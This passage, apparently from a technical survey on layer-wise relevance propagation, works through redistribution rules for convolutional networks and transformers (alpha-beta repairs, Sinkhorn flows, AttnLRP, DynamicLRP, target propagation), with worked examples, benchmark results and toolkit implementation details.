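| Alpha-beta | $\alpha z_{ij}^+ / \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+ - \beta z_{ij}^- / \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-$ | Contributions of both signs |

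LRP-0 needs a condition on signs because its reference can be negative, whereas proportions cannot. For a relevance of 1, contributions of 2 and −1 give LRP-0 shares of 2 and −1. Comparing only absolute sizes would also accept shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which have the same proportions. The paper therefore requires that the flows at each neuron either all match the signs of the reference or all have the opposite signs. Only the shares 2 and −1 then give zero mismatch while satisfying both this condition and conservation.

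When the reference is non-negative, the objective also equals the relative entropy between two random walks that start at the output and end at an input. Zhang and colleagues had already used such a walk in excitation backpropagation.

### Neurons with contributions of one sign

The last condition in the table shows a gap in the alpha-beta rule. The rule conserves relevance locally only if a neuron has both positive and negative contributions, though *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* presents it as locally conservative. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with only positive contributions passes on twice its relevance, so the two-layer network's output of 3 became a total of 9. A neuron with only negative contributions would pass on −1 times its relevance.

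The fix is to split such a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions it does have, ignoring α and β. In the two-layer network, neuron $h_1$ then splits its relevance of 6 into 4 and 2 instead of passing on 8 and 4. The final relevances change from (2, 7) to (−2, 5), which sum to 3.

The faulty flow has the right proportions at every neuron, so its mismatch is also zero. The conservation constraint, rather than the entropy, rules it out. Adding up the relevances after each layer would reveal the same error without any optimisation theory.

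Relevances can still jump under the repaired rule. In the two-layer network with $x_2 = 1$, neuron $h_2$ switches on as $x_1$ rises past 0.5. Before that, the output has only positive contributions and the relevances are close to (1, 2). Once $h_2$ makes a negative contribution, however small, it receives a fixed share, −3, and the relevances jump to about (−4, 7). Under z-plus, they stay at (1, 2) on both sides. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, apart from max-pooling, the repaired rule produces a jump at an isolated switching point only if the neuron supplies the first contribution of its sign to a neuron above, and that z-plus never does.

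### Weights that depend on activity

Because the theorem applies to each neuron separately, α and β can differ from neuron to neuron. Gibaru and Nyiri try setting α to a neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. The most active neuron then passes all its relevance to its positive contributions, as under z-plus, while a neuron half as active splits its relevance equally between its positive and negative contributions.

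They compare this to Hebb's principle in neuroscience, that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. The analogy applies only to the split between positive and negative contributions, and the network's weights do not change.

Since β = α − 1, β is now negative or zero. When it is negative, inputs that lower a neuron's activation receive positive relevance. Setting α to 1/2 reproduces the 2015 paper's split, which gave the largest share of the example neuron's relevance to the only input that lowered its activation. Giving such inputs positive relevance makes the map hard to read as evidence for the class, even if it scores well on a perturbation test.

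### Sinkhorn relevance propagation

The theorem compares proportions within each neuron. Sinkhorn relevance propagation compares the amounts on the edges instead. With a positive reference, it looks for the conserving flow that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{edges}} \left( R_{i \leftarrow j} \log \frac{R_{i \leftarrow j}}{\rho_{ij}} - R_{i \leftarrow j} + \rho_{ij} \right).$$

The reference is normally the set of positive contributions. These do not usually form a conserving flow, so the method cannot match the reference on every edge and has to balance the deviation on one edge against deviations on others.

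Suppose a network has one input with a value of 1 and two hidden units. The weights from the input are 1 and 1, and the weights to the output are 4 and 1, so the output is 5. Along the path through the first unit, the contributions are 1 in the lower layer and 4 in the top layer. Along the path through the second, both are 1. LRP divides the output using only the top-layer contributions, so it sends 4 through the first unit and 1 through the second.

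For the Sinkhorn rule, let $a$ be the flow through the first unit and $b = 5 - a$ the flow through the second. Conservation requires the same amount on both edges of a path. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\log \frac{a}{1} + \log \frac{a}{4} = 2 \log \frac{b}{1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = 2b.$$

The first unit therefore gets 10/3 and the second 5/3. The objective is 2.11 for this flow and 2.55 for the LRP flow. It stays above zero here, unlike the minimum in the theorem, because no conserving flow matches the reference exactly.

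In a large network, the method finds the flow by giving each neuron a positive factor $\varphi$, with $\varphi = 1$ at the inputs, and writing

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \rho_{ij}\, \frac{\varphi_j}{\varphi_i}.$$

The method then adjusts the factors one at a time. In the example, with every factor at 1, the first hidden unit receives 4 from above and passes on 1. Changing its factor to 2 makes both amounts 2. The second unit is already balanced at 1, so the output now sends down 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 5, and raising its factor to 5/3 corrects this. That change unbalances the hidden units, so the next sweep adjusts them. The factors converge to 10/3 and 5/3 for the hidden units and 25/9 for the output. This repeated rescaling is the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard tool in optimal transport.

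A serious weakness of the Sinkhorn rule is that rescaling the weights can change its result even when the network still computes the same function. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 raises the unit's activation from 1 to 9, but leaves its contribution to the output at 4 and the network's function unchanged. LRP still sends 4 through the unit. Under the Sinkhorn rule, the contributions on that path are now 9 and 4, so $a = 6b$ and the unit gets 30/7, about 4.29, instead of 3.33.

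If the two hidden units take input from separate pixels, the same change would appear in the heatmap. The hidden units of a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's function, and doing so could move the first unit's share anywhere between 0 and 5. Sarpong and Commey warn more generally that custom rules can lose implementation invariance, the property that two implementations of the same function get the same explanation.

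A second version includes negative contributions as counter-evidence. Raw contributions add up to far more than the output, so it first computes the z-plus flow and then scales the negative contributions to match. A parameter λ sets their weight. Setting λ = 0 gives z-plus, and the experiments use λ = 1.

### Results on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri tested six rules on VGG-16, applying each at every layer except max-pooling, where all the relevance goes to the largest value. They measured perturbation scores, bias shares and times on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. For localisation, they measured the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal in 200 pet photographs. For class dependence, they calculated the correlation between the absolute relevance maps of the two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs. A correlation of 1 means that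 the pixels have the same ranking in both maps.

| Rule | Perturbation score (ABPC) | Logit left on biases | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between classes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 92% | 0.736 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Z-plus | 0.431 | 16% | 0.816 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, repaired | 0.431 | 32% | 0.855 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Alpha-beta, activity weights | 0.419 | 10% | 0.785 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
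| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 9% | 0.642 | 1.00 | 22 |
| Sinkhorn with counter-evidence | 0.427 | 40% | 0.820 | 1.00 | 93 |
| Random map | −0.001 | – | 0.577 | – | – |

Neither Sinkhorn rule improves on z-plus in the perturbation test. The basic version takes about 140 times as long as z-plus and scores much lower, and its maps follow edges and textures. The version with counter-evidence scores consistently lower than z-plus, but only by 0.004, and it takes 93 seconds per image.

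The repaired alpha-beta rule ties with z-plus on the perturbation score and puts the most relevance on the animal. However, every rule except LRP-0 ranks the pixels almost identically for the two classes, so these rules can show where the animal is but give little information about why the network chose one class over another. The comparison uses absolute values, so it would not detect a difference only in sign.

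The paper's noise test fits the theory of jumps. Tiny noise changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, as the first section described, but changed the z-plus map by only 0.06%, the repaired alpha-beta map by 0.073% and the activity-weighted map by 0.11%. The noise also changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows, which can make the map jump under any of these rules.

### Results on ConvNeXt-Tiny

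Hidden values in ConvNeXt-Tiny can be negative, so neurons whose contributions all have one sign are a practical problem. Ordinary z-plus lost 45% of the logit in the median photograph. The loss occurred where a residual connection added two negative terms, which left no positive contribution to receive relevance. The repaired version conserved the whole logit.

Activity weights gave the highest perturbation score, 0.249, compared with 0.216 for both repaired z-plus and LRP-0. LRP-0 tied with z-plus here despite coming far behind it on VGG-16. Gradient times input, which differs from LRP-0 in this network, scored only 0.063. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 conserved the logit, but the absolute values of its relevances summed to 21 times the logit.

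In another test, Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the most relevant 10% of pixels and blurred the rest. The network still recognised the correct class in 47% of photographs with activity weights and in 41% with repaired z-plus. Measuring each neuron's activity from the lowest value in its layer rather than from zero raised the result for activity weights to 53%. Both formulas for activity are hand-set, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

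### Tracing a region through the network

The relevance flow also shows which hidden units handle the evidence from a chosen region of the image. The calculation sets every pixel in the region to 1 and every other input to 0, then passes these values upward. Each neuron takes the average of the values below it, weighted by the fraction of its relevance that the redistribution rule sends to each input. The resulting value is the share of the neuron's relevance that ends in the region.

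If the region is $x_1$ in the two-layer network under z-plus, neuron $h_1$ gets a value of 2/3. Its relevance is 3, so 2 units of that relevance end at $x_1$. Across a full layer, these amounts add up to the region's total relevance. Concept relevance propagation, an existing method, works in the other direction. It starts from a hidden channel and finds the pixels that contribute to it.

Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to VGG-16 and 200 photographs of cats and dogs, dividing each image into head, body and background. In the median photograph, the head covered 21% of the image and received 51% of the pixel relevance under z-plus. Relevance per unit of area was 2.5 times as high in the head as in the body, and it was higher in the head in 198 of the 200 photographs.

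Half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Only three of the ten leading channels for the head were also among the ten leading channels for the body. The researchers state that these figures describe how the chosen rule distributes relevance and do not test the channels' causal effects. Switching off the 24 channels and measuring the change in the logit would test their effect.

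### What the optimisation decides

For the classical rules, Gibaru and Nyiri claim too much when they present their principle as a replacement for heuristic redistribution. The minimum is zero, so the optimisation reproduces the proportions in the reference exactly, and for alpha-beta the reference is the rule's own fraction. The hand-made choice has moved from the rule to the reference, as they acknowledge.

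Almost any conserving rule solves such an optimisation problem for some choice of reference. If no neuron has zero relevance, the rule's own flow can serve as the reference, and the theorem then gives that flow as the solution. For example, the equal split, which ignores the weights, is the unique minimiser when the reference is 1 on every edge. Deep Taylor decomposition has the same weakness, and Sixt and Landgraf concluded that there is no principled way to choose its roots and rules.

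An optimisation problem with a real trade-off also leaves a choice to be made. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, explain transformers by sending as much flow as possible between the output and the input words without exceeding the capacity of any connection. Several flows can reach the same maximum and give different explanations. The method makes the solution unique by adding a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a flow approaches its bounds. Someone still has to set the capacities, and the paper offers three options, based on attention weights, their gradients or the product of the two.

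The formulation still helps separate what a rule must satisfy from what its designer can choose. It gives one conservation condition for networks with skipped layers, makes the failure of the alpha-beta rule easy to diagnose, and supports exact accounting by region. It also allows new optimisation problems, such as one that replaces strict conservation with an adjustable penalty, which Gibaru and Nyiri propose but do not test.

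The theorem also covers many composites, because the reference can be the signed contributions near the output and the positive contributions in lower layers. Such composites are the usual hand-made remedy for both the noise of LRP-0 and the class-insensitive maps of z-plus. The experiments include none of them, so it remains unknown whether any of the new rules improves on this remedy.

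## Redistributing relevance through transformers

The rules in the previous sections assume that a neuron adds up activations multiplied by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations by other activations and divide them by their own spread. Applying a rule for weighted sums to these operations can double the relevance, and using the plain gradient can lose nearly all of it.

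### Attention and layer normalisation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector. Attention lets one token draw on others. Linear layers compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update a token, the network compares its query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$, which gives a score $u_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $p_i$, which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

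$$u_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_m e^{u_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A transformer runs many of these calculations, called heads, side by side, and alternates them with feed-forward layers of ordinary neurons.

In this example, an attention head with $d = 1$ has a query of 1, keys of 1.386 and 0, and values of 2 and 7. The attention scores are 1.386 and 0, the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is 1.6 + 1.4 = 3. This output is the score to explain.

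LRP-0 can treat the attention weights as fixed and assign relevances of 1.6 and 1.4 to the values, or treat the values as fixed and assign the same relevances to the attention weights. Both factors depend on the input, so there is reason to assign relevance to both, but doing so distributes 6 units instead of 3. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the epsilon and z-plus rules double the relevance in this way at every product of two activation matrices.

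Gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance here either. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the total relevance changes by twice the covariance between the scores and the values, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. In the example the covariance is −1.11, so the inputs receive a total of 3 − 2.22 = 0.78.

Layer normalisation is worse. It subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation:

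$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon}}.$$

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient times input keeps only the fraction $\varepsilon/(\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance. With a variance of 1 and the usual ε of 0.000001, that is about a millionth. This happens because the total of gradient times input measures the gradient in the direction that scales all the activations together. Doubling them leaves the normalised values practically unchanged, so that gradient is close to zero.

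### Holding the attention weights and the scale constant

The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose is to treat the awkward quantities as constants during the backward pass. With the attention weights fixed, attention becomes a weighted sum of the values, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(v_i) = \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_m p_m v_m}\, R(o).$$

The AH rule, for attention head, treats the attention weights as constants. The LN rule does the same with the standard deviation in layer normalisation, so only the subtraction of the mean affects how relevance is redistributed.

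Suppose the activations are 3 and 1, which normalise to 1 and −1, and the output is $3y_1 + y_2 = 2$. Gradient times input gives both activations a relevance of almost zero. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the output becomes $x_1 - x_2$, so the relevances are 3 and −1, which add up to the output of 2.

Both rules take very little code. The user marks the attention weights and standard deviations as constants for the gradient calculation and then runs gradient times input as usual.

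Ali and colleagues tested the rules on seven text datasets and two graph datasets, one of molecules and one of digits cut into patches. They started from a sentence of placeholders, restored the words from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct class as they did so. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, gradient times input scored 0.847, the AH rule 0.855, the LN rule 0.907 and the two rules together 0.908. The combination scored best on all nine datasets, but most of the improvement came from the LN rule. On two of the datasets, the AH rule alone scored slightly below gradient times input.

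These maps also followed the output score closely, apart from relevance lost to biases. But on the digit graphs, the totals from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the score.

A drawback of the AH rule is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. If a question makes a head attend to the right sentence in a document, the rule assigns relevance through that head to the sentence but not to the question.

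According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and the ordinary gradient elsewhere, including in the feed-forward layers. At GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, using the gradient increases the relevance by 29% when the input is 1.

### Separate rules for products, softmax and normalisation

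AttnLRP sends relevance through the queries and keys as well. It has a rule for each operation that is not a weighted sum.

A product of $N$ activations divides its relevance equally, so each factor gets $1/N$. For attention, the method first splits the output's relevance among the terms $p_i v_i$ and then halves each share:

$$R(p_i) = \sum_c \frac{p_i v_{ic}}{2\,o_c + \varepsilon}\, R(o_c),$$

where $c$ runs over the components of the value vectors. Each value receives the matching half, summed over all the queries that used it.

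For softmax, the method expands the function around the actual scores:

$$R(u_i) = u_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_m R(p_m) \Big).$$

These relevances don't sum to the incoming relevance, because the expansion has a constant term that acts as a hidden bias and absorbs the remainder. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because softmax gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$ even when every score is zero, so some of the output does not come from the scores.

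In normalisation, relevance passes unchanged through the division, so $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$ for $y_i = x_i/g(x)$, and the epsilon rule handles the subtraction of the mean. This gives the LN rule again. Relevance also passes unchanged through activation functions with one input and one output.

In the example head, the terms 1.6 and 1.4 give the values 0.8 and 0.7 and give the attention weights the same. The first score then receives

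$$1.386 \times (0.8 - 0.8 \times 1.5) = -0.55,$$

and the second receives 0 because the score itself is 0. The hidden bias keeps 2.05. The first score is the product of the query and the first key, so each of them gets −0.28. If the key and the value of a token both come from that token's vector, without biases, the totals are as follows.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query token | Kept by the hidden bias |
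|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 1.40 | −1.11 | – |
| AH rule | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.28 | 2.05 |
| Fall in the output when the vector is set to zero | −0.50 | 1.40 | −1.50 | – |

The first token draws attention away from the second, which has the larger value, so setting the first token to zero raises the output from 3 to 3.5. The AH rule ranks the first token highest because it counts only the 1.6 that the token adds. AttnLRP ranks the second token highest and correctly gives the query negative relevance, since setting the query to zero would spread the attention evenly and raise the output to 4.5.

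This correction isn't always enough. With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8, both methods rank the first token higher. Yet zeroing the second token lowers the output by 2, while zeroing the first lowers it by 1. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about such mismatches.

### Why the softmax needs a bias

Earlier versions of LRP for transformers conserved relevance exactly at the softmax. Some passed each attention weight's relevance unchanged to its score, and others divided the bias's share equally among the scores. In the example, passing relevance unchanged would give the second score 0.7 units although its value is 0, and the next step down would then divide by zero.

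Achtibat and colleagues show the effect on the language model LLaMA 2-7B answering a question about Mount Everest. With either older softmax rule, the relevances ran from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the map looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or constant attention weights, they stayed between −4 and 4.

The softmax rule also has a weakness when one attention weight is close to 1. The term in brackets is then close to zero, so almost no relevance reaches the scores. The value still receives half of the relevance, so the map isn't blank, but the query and key that produced the high weight receive almost none.

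The equal split of products also depends on the choice of baseline. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, where neither factor produces anything without the other. But attention weights start from an even spread, not zero. If the baseline for the first weight in the example is 0.5, the Shapley values of the term 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 are 1.3 for the value and 0.3 for the attention weight, instead of 0.8 each.

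The relevance each factor receives also depends on how the code groups multiplications. If three factors are multiplied in one step, each gets a third of the relevance. If the code multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, the first two get a quarter each and the third gets half, although the function is the same.

### What AttnLRP gained in tests

Achtibat and colleagues ran the perturbation test on the vision transformer ViT-B-16 and on LLaMA 2-7B, which they tested on film reviews and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. They set the removed pixels or token vectors to zero. For SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, they instead counted how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer.

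| Method | ViT-B-16 | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
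| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The gap between AttnLRP and constant attention weights is small on Flan-T5 and very large on Mixtral, mostly because of components outside attention. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of activations. Mixtral also uses another softmax to route each token to a few of its eight "expert" subnetworks. When Achtibat and colleagues switched on their rules one part at a time, accuracy on Mixtral rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 with the product rule in the gated layers, and to 0.96 with the softmax rule in the router.

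AttnLRP did not always score highest. On a second SQuAD measure, which compares the answer with all the tokens that have positive relevance, a method that suppresses one token at a time scored 0.83 on Mixtral, against 0.72 for AttnLRP. Both SQuAD measures assume that the model relies only on the answer text, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite true.

The attention rules made little difference for the vision transformer. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and adding relevance for queries and keys raised it only to 6.19. Two larger vision transformers showed the same pattern. The language models didn't need the gamma rule, since their maps had no visible noise. Achtibat and colleagues suggest this has to do with text being made of discrete tokens, but they don't test the idea.

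### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods discard the relevance belonging to this information.

In the simplest design, the network adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token's vector $E_i$. The epsilon rule then divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$:

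$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i).$$

If a token vector contributes 3 to one component of the input and its position vector contributes 1, a proportional split of that component's 4 units of relevance gives 3 to the token and 1 to the position. A relevance map of the token vectors alone would omit the position's unit.

Many current language models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the position, so their product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a second factor and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They collect these shares in every layer, keep only the positive ones, and add them to the token's positive relevance.

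On LLaMA 2-7B with film reviews, this lowered one error measure from 7.63 under AttnLRP to 6.52. The measure is the squared change in the output as the test restores tokens in order of relevance. On LLaMA 3-8B with multiple-choice questions, the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3. The text reports a 51% improvement on Tiny-LLaMA for the full method, but the published scores give 39%. The 51% is the result for a variant that uses only positional relevance.

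Results on vision transformers were mixed. For all three sizes of the DeiT model, removing the least relevant patches first did less damage when the new method ranked the patches. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the new method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

Positional relevance alone roughly matched AttnLRP, but the formula suggests that the "position only" map largely shows the relevance that passed through the attention scores. The rotation always receives half of the relevance of the query and the key, which depend on the token's content as much as on its position. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that word order mattered as much as the words.

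Dropping the negative shares also breaks the conservation that Bakish and colleagues prove for their rules. In the example head, the query and the first key each have a relevance of −0.28, so their rotations would each get −0.14, which would then be set to zero. When the researchers let positive and negative shares cancel across layers instead, the scores got worse. This gives the choice some support, but it means the map can't show positions that count against the answer.

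### Rules for elementary operations

Every new architecture so far has needed its own rules or at least adapted code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove this need with DynamicLRP. Deep learning libraries already record every operation a network performs, such as an addition or a matrix product, in a graph that they use to compute gradients. DynamicLRP assigns a relevance rule to each type of operation and applies these rules while traversing the same graph.

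The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder called a promise and continues down both branches:

1. At each operation it passes, it records how to recompute that operation and how to redistribute relevance through it.
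2. When it reaches an operation whose output it can recover from stored values, it runs the recorded calculations upward to rebuild the missing term.
3. Once it has both terms, it divides the relevance and sends the shares down through the recorded rules.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock, because one branch may wait for a value that only the other can supply. The algorithm then searches ahead for that value before propagating any relevance. Lee and Millan Arias prove that its running time grows no faster than that of an ordinary backward pass.

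They implemented rules for 47 operations and checked them against 15 networks for images, text and sound, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The rules covered 31,440 of the networks' 31,465 operations, but this figure doesn't show whether the resulting maps are faithful. The faithfulness tests used four networks.

| Network | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, perturbation score | 1.77 | 1.69 with Zennit |
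| ViT-B-16, perturbation score | 1.46 | 1.46 with AttnLRP |
| RoBERTa-large, top token inside the correct answer | 93.7% | – |
| Flan-T5-large, top token inside the correct answer | 95.1% | – |

On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 images explained per second versus 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB versus 0.96 GB). The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which image dataset was used with which network.

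The term "model-agnostic" fits the code better than the rules. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias did not propagate relevance through the softmax, as Ali and colleagues had also chosen, and they set γ by hand.

Working with small operations also makes the result depend on how the program is written. A normalisation layer stored as one operation can pass all its relevance to the activations. If the code instead multiplies the activations by one over their standard deviation, the equal-split rule for products would send half the relevance towards the standard deviation. For addition, the paper suggests splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values, so terms of 5 and −4 get 5/9 and 4/9. This split is stable, but it gives positive relevance to the −4 term, which lowered the sum.

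### Sending a target backward instead

Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) comes from a different line of work. A language model computes a word's logit as the dot product of its final vector with a fixed target vector $t$ for that word. If the last layer is a matrix $W$, then $t \cdot (Wx) = (W^\top t) \cdot x$, so $W^\top t$ is the target one layer down. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) carries the target back to the input and scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the target there.

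Attention and gated layers are not linear, so LTP propagates relevance through one path at a time while holding the others constant. It then combines the results in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. In attention, the default weights are 1/2 for the value path and 1/4 each for the query and key paths. In gated layers, each of the two factors gets a weight of 1/2.

AttnLRP divides relevance in the same proportions. It gives half of each product's relevance to the value and half to the attention weight, then splits what passes through the softmax equally between query and key. LTP also uses AttnLRP's expansion of the softmax and treats the normalisation as constant. With the default weights, LTP's formulas therefore match those of AttnLRP with the epsilon rule, apart from small stabilising constants.

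The paper's main comparisons leave out LRP, so they can't show an advantage over it. They compare LTP with other methods on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jantsch and colleagues score each method by taking the probability when only the most relevant tokens remain and subtracting the probability when those tokens are zeroed. LTP scored 28.1 on factual sentences, 74.8 on SQuAD and 30.2 on film reviews. The best other method on each dataset, always one based on simple attention maps, scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9.

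They also compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation, reruns the model and records the change. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Over 1,024 attention heads, the two methods had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had hardly any effect and their order was mostly noise.

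The hidden softmax bias matters over many layers. Jantsch and colleagues measured a loss of about 2.3% of the relevance per layer. LTP came closer to conserving relevance than gradient times input did, but still fell well short. At the input, the average gap between the total relevance and the logit was 0.73 on their normalised scale for LTP, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

### What people use the rules for

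LRP was useful for studying the internal components of transformers before it produced good relevance maps of their inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score the attention heads of a translation model, and stopped propagating relevance at the layer of interest because it didn't need scores for the input words.

LRP can also help find circuits, the sets of heads and neurons responsible for one behaviour. Activation patching has to rerun the model for every component to find a circuit. On SQuAD, this took Jantsch and colleagues 5,371 seconds, compared with 129 seconds for LTP's single backward pass. RelP (relevance patching), a 2025 method by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, starts from a faster, gradient-based approximation of patching and replaces the gradients with LRP coefficients.

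Relevance can also help identify individual neurons to edit. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model, Phi-1.5, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The demonstration is striking, but it involves only a few hand-picked neurons and gives little evidence of how often such edits work.

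Ali and colleagues looked for bias in a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative scores. They found no consistent difference between male and female names in film reviews. However, "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" pushed it towards negative.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. It uses the absolute relevance of each input variable, averaged over many examples, as a low-compute proxy for the average squared gradient. The two measures can rank variables differently if the inputs have different scales.

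### How much tuning transformer rules have had

People set all of these rules by hand. AttnLRP derives its rules from Taylor expansions, but people still chose the expansion points, which are the actual scores for the softmax and zero for the normalisation. Expanding the normalisation at the actual activations would have lost nearly all the relevance, as the gradient does.

Tuning has mostly concerned the ordinary linear layers. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues searched over the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules for each type of layer. The best composite used the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in the convolution and γ = 0.05 in the linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule inside attention. This composite was best whether or not the queries and keys received relevance, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need other values. Lee and Millan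 Arias used γ = 130 in the convolution and γ = 0.001 in the linear layers of the same architecture, so there is no settled default.

Hatefi and colleagues also tuned composites for ViT-B-16 in their pruning study.

The equal split between factors has been studied less, though it affects every attention head and gated layer. Jantsch and colleagues used factual sentences to test different splits between the paths that carry content (values and their counterparts in gated layers) and those that control it (queries, keys and gates). The best share for content was between 50% and 70% for ranking input tokens, but about 20% for ranking heads and neurons. They kept 50% for both as a compromise, so someone who needs only one of these rankings could probably improve it by tuning the split.

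## What the software toolkits offer and how their results differ

Most propagation rules, including those for transformers, take only a few lines of code, because any library that computes gradients already performs most of the required computation. Several toolkits implement these rules, and their results usually agree on simple networks. When the results differ, the cause is often a default setting or a layer that a toolkit skipped, neither of which triggers an error message.

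### A rule as a modified gradient pass

Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* breaks the LRP-0, epsilon and gamma rules into the same four steps: a forward pass with altered weights, a division, a backward pass and a multiplication by the input. The example neuron from the section on hand-set rules has inputs (4, 1, 1), weights (1, 2, −2), no bias and a relevance of 4. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, the code is:

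```
w_mod = w + 1 * max(w, 0)           # (2, 4, -2)
z     = sum(a * w_mod)              # 8 + 4 - 2 = 10
s     = R / z                       # 4 / 10 = 0.4, a constant from here on
c     = gradient of s * z w.r.t. a  # 0.4 * (2, 4, -2) = (0.8, 1.6, -0.8)
R_in  = a * c                       # (3.2, 1.6, -0.8)
```

The epsilon rule leaves the weights unchanged and adds ε to `z` before the division. Z-plus keeps only the positive weights, and alpha-beta runs the steps separately for positive and negative contributions.

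In a fully connected layer, the fourth line is a multiplication by the weight matrix. For a convolution, that matrix would be enormous. The second convolution of VGG-16 has 3.2 million inputs and as many outputs, so its matrix would have about 10 trillion entries, although each output depends on only 576 inputs. The gradient routine computes the same product without building the matrix, and the same code works for every linear layer.

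The code must treat `s` as a constant in the fourth line. If the library also differentiates through the division, `s * z` reduces to `R`, so its gradient is zero and the map is blank.

### The software in 2019

Alber described this technique in 2019 for Keras, a library built on TensorFlow, and divided explanation methods into two groups. Some only call the model or its gradient repeatedly on altered inputs. Others rewrite the backward pass, so they need access to the layers.

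Methods that only call the model work on any network but are slow. In Alber's examples, one image took 32 evaluations with integrated gradients, 1,000 with LIME and 3,136 with occlusion, which covers one patch of 4 by 4 pixels at a time. The printed code uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which would take 784 evaluations. A propagation method needs one backward pass and some repeated calculations inside the layers.

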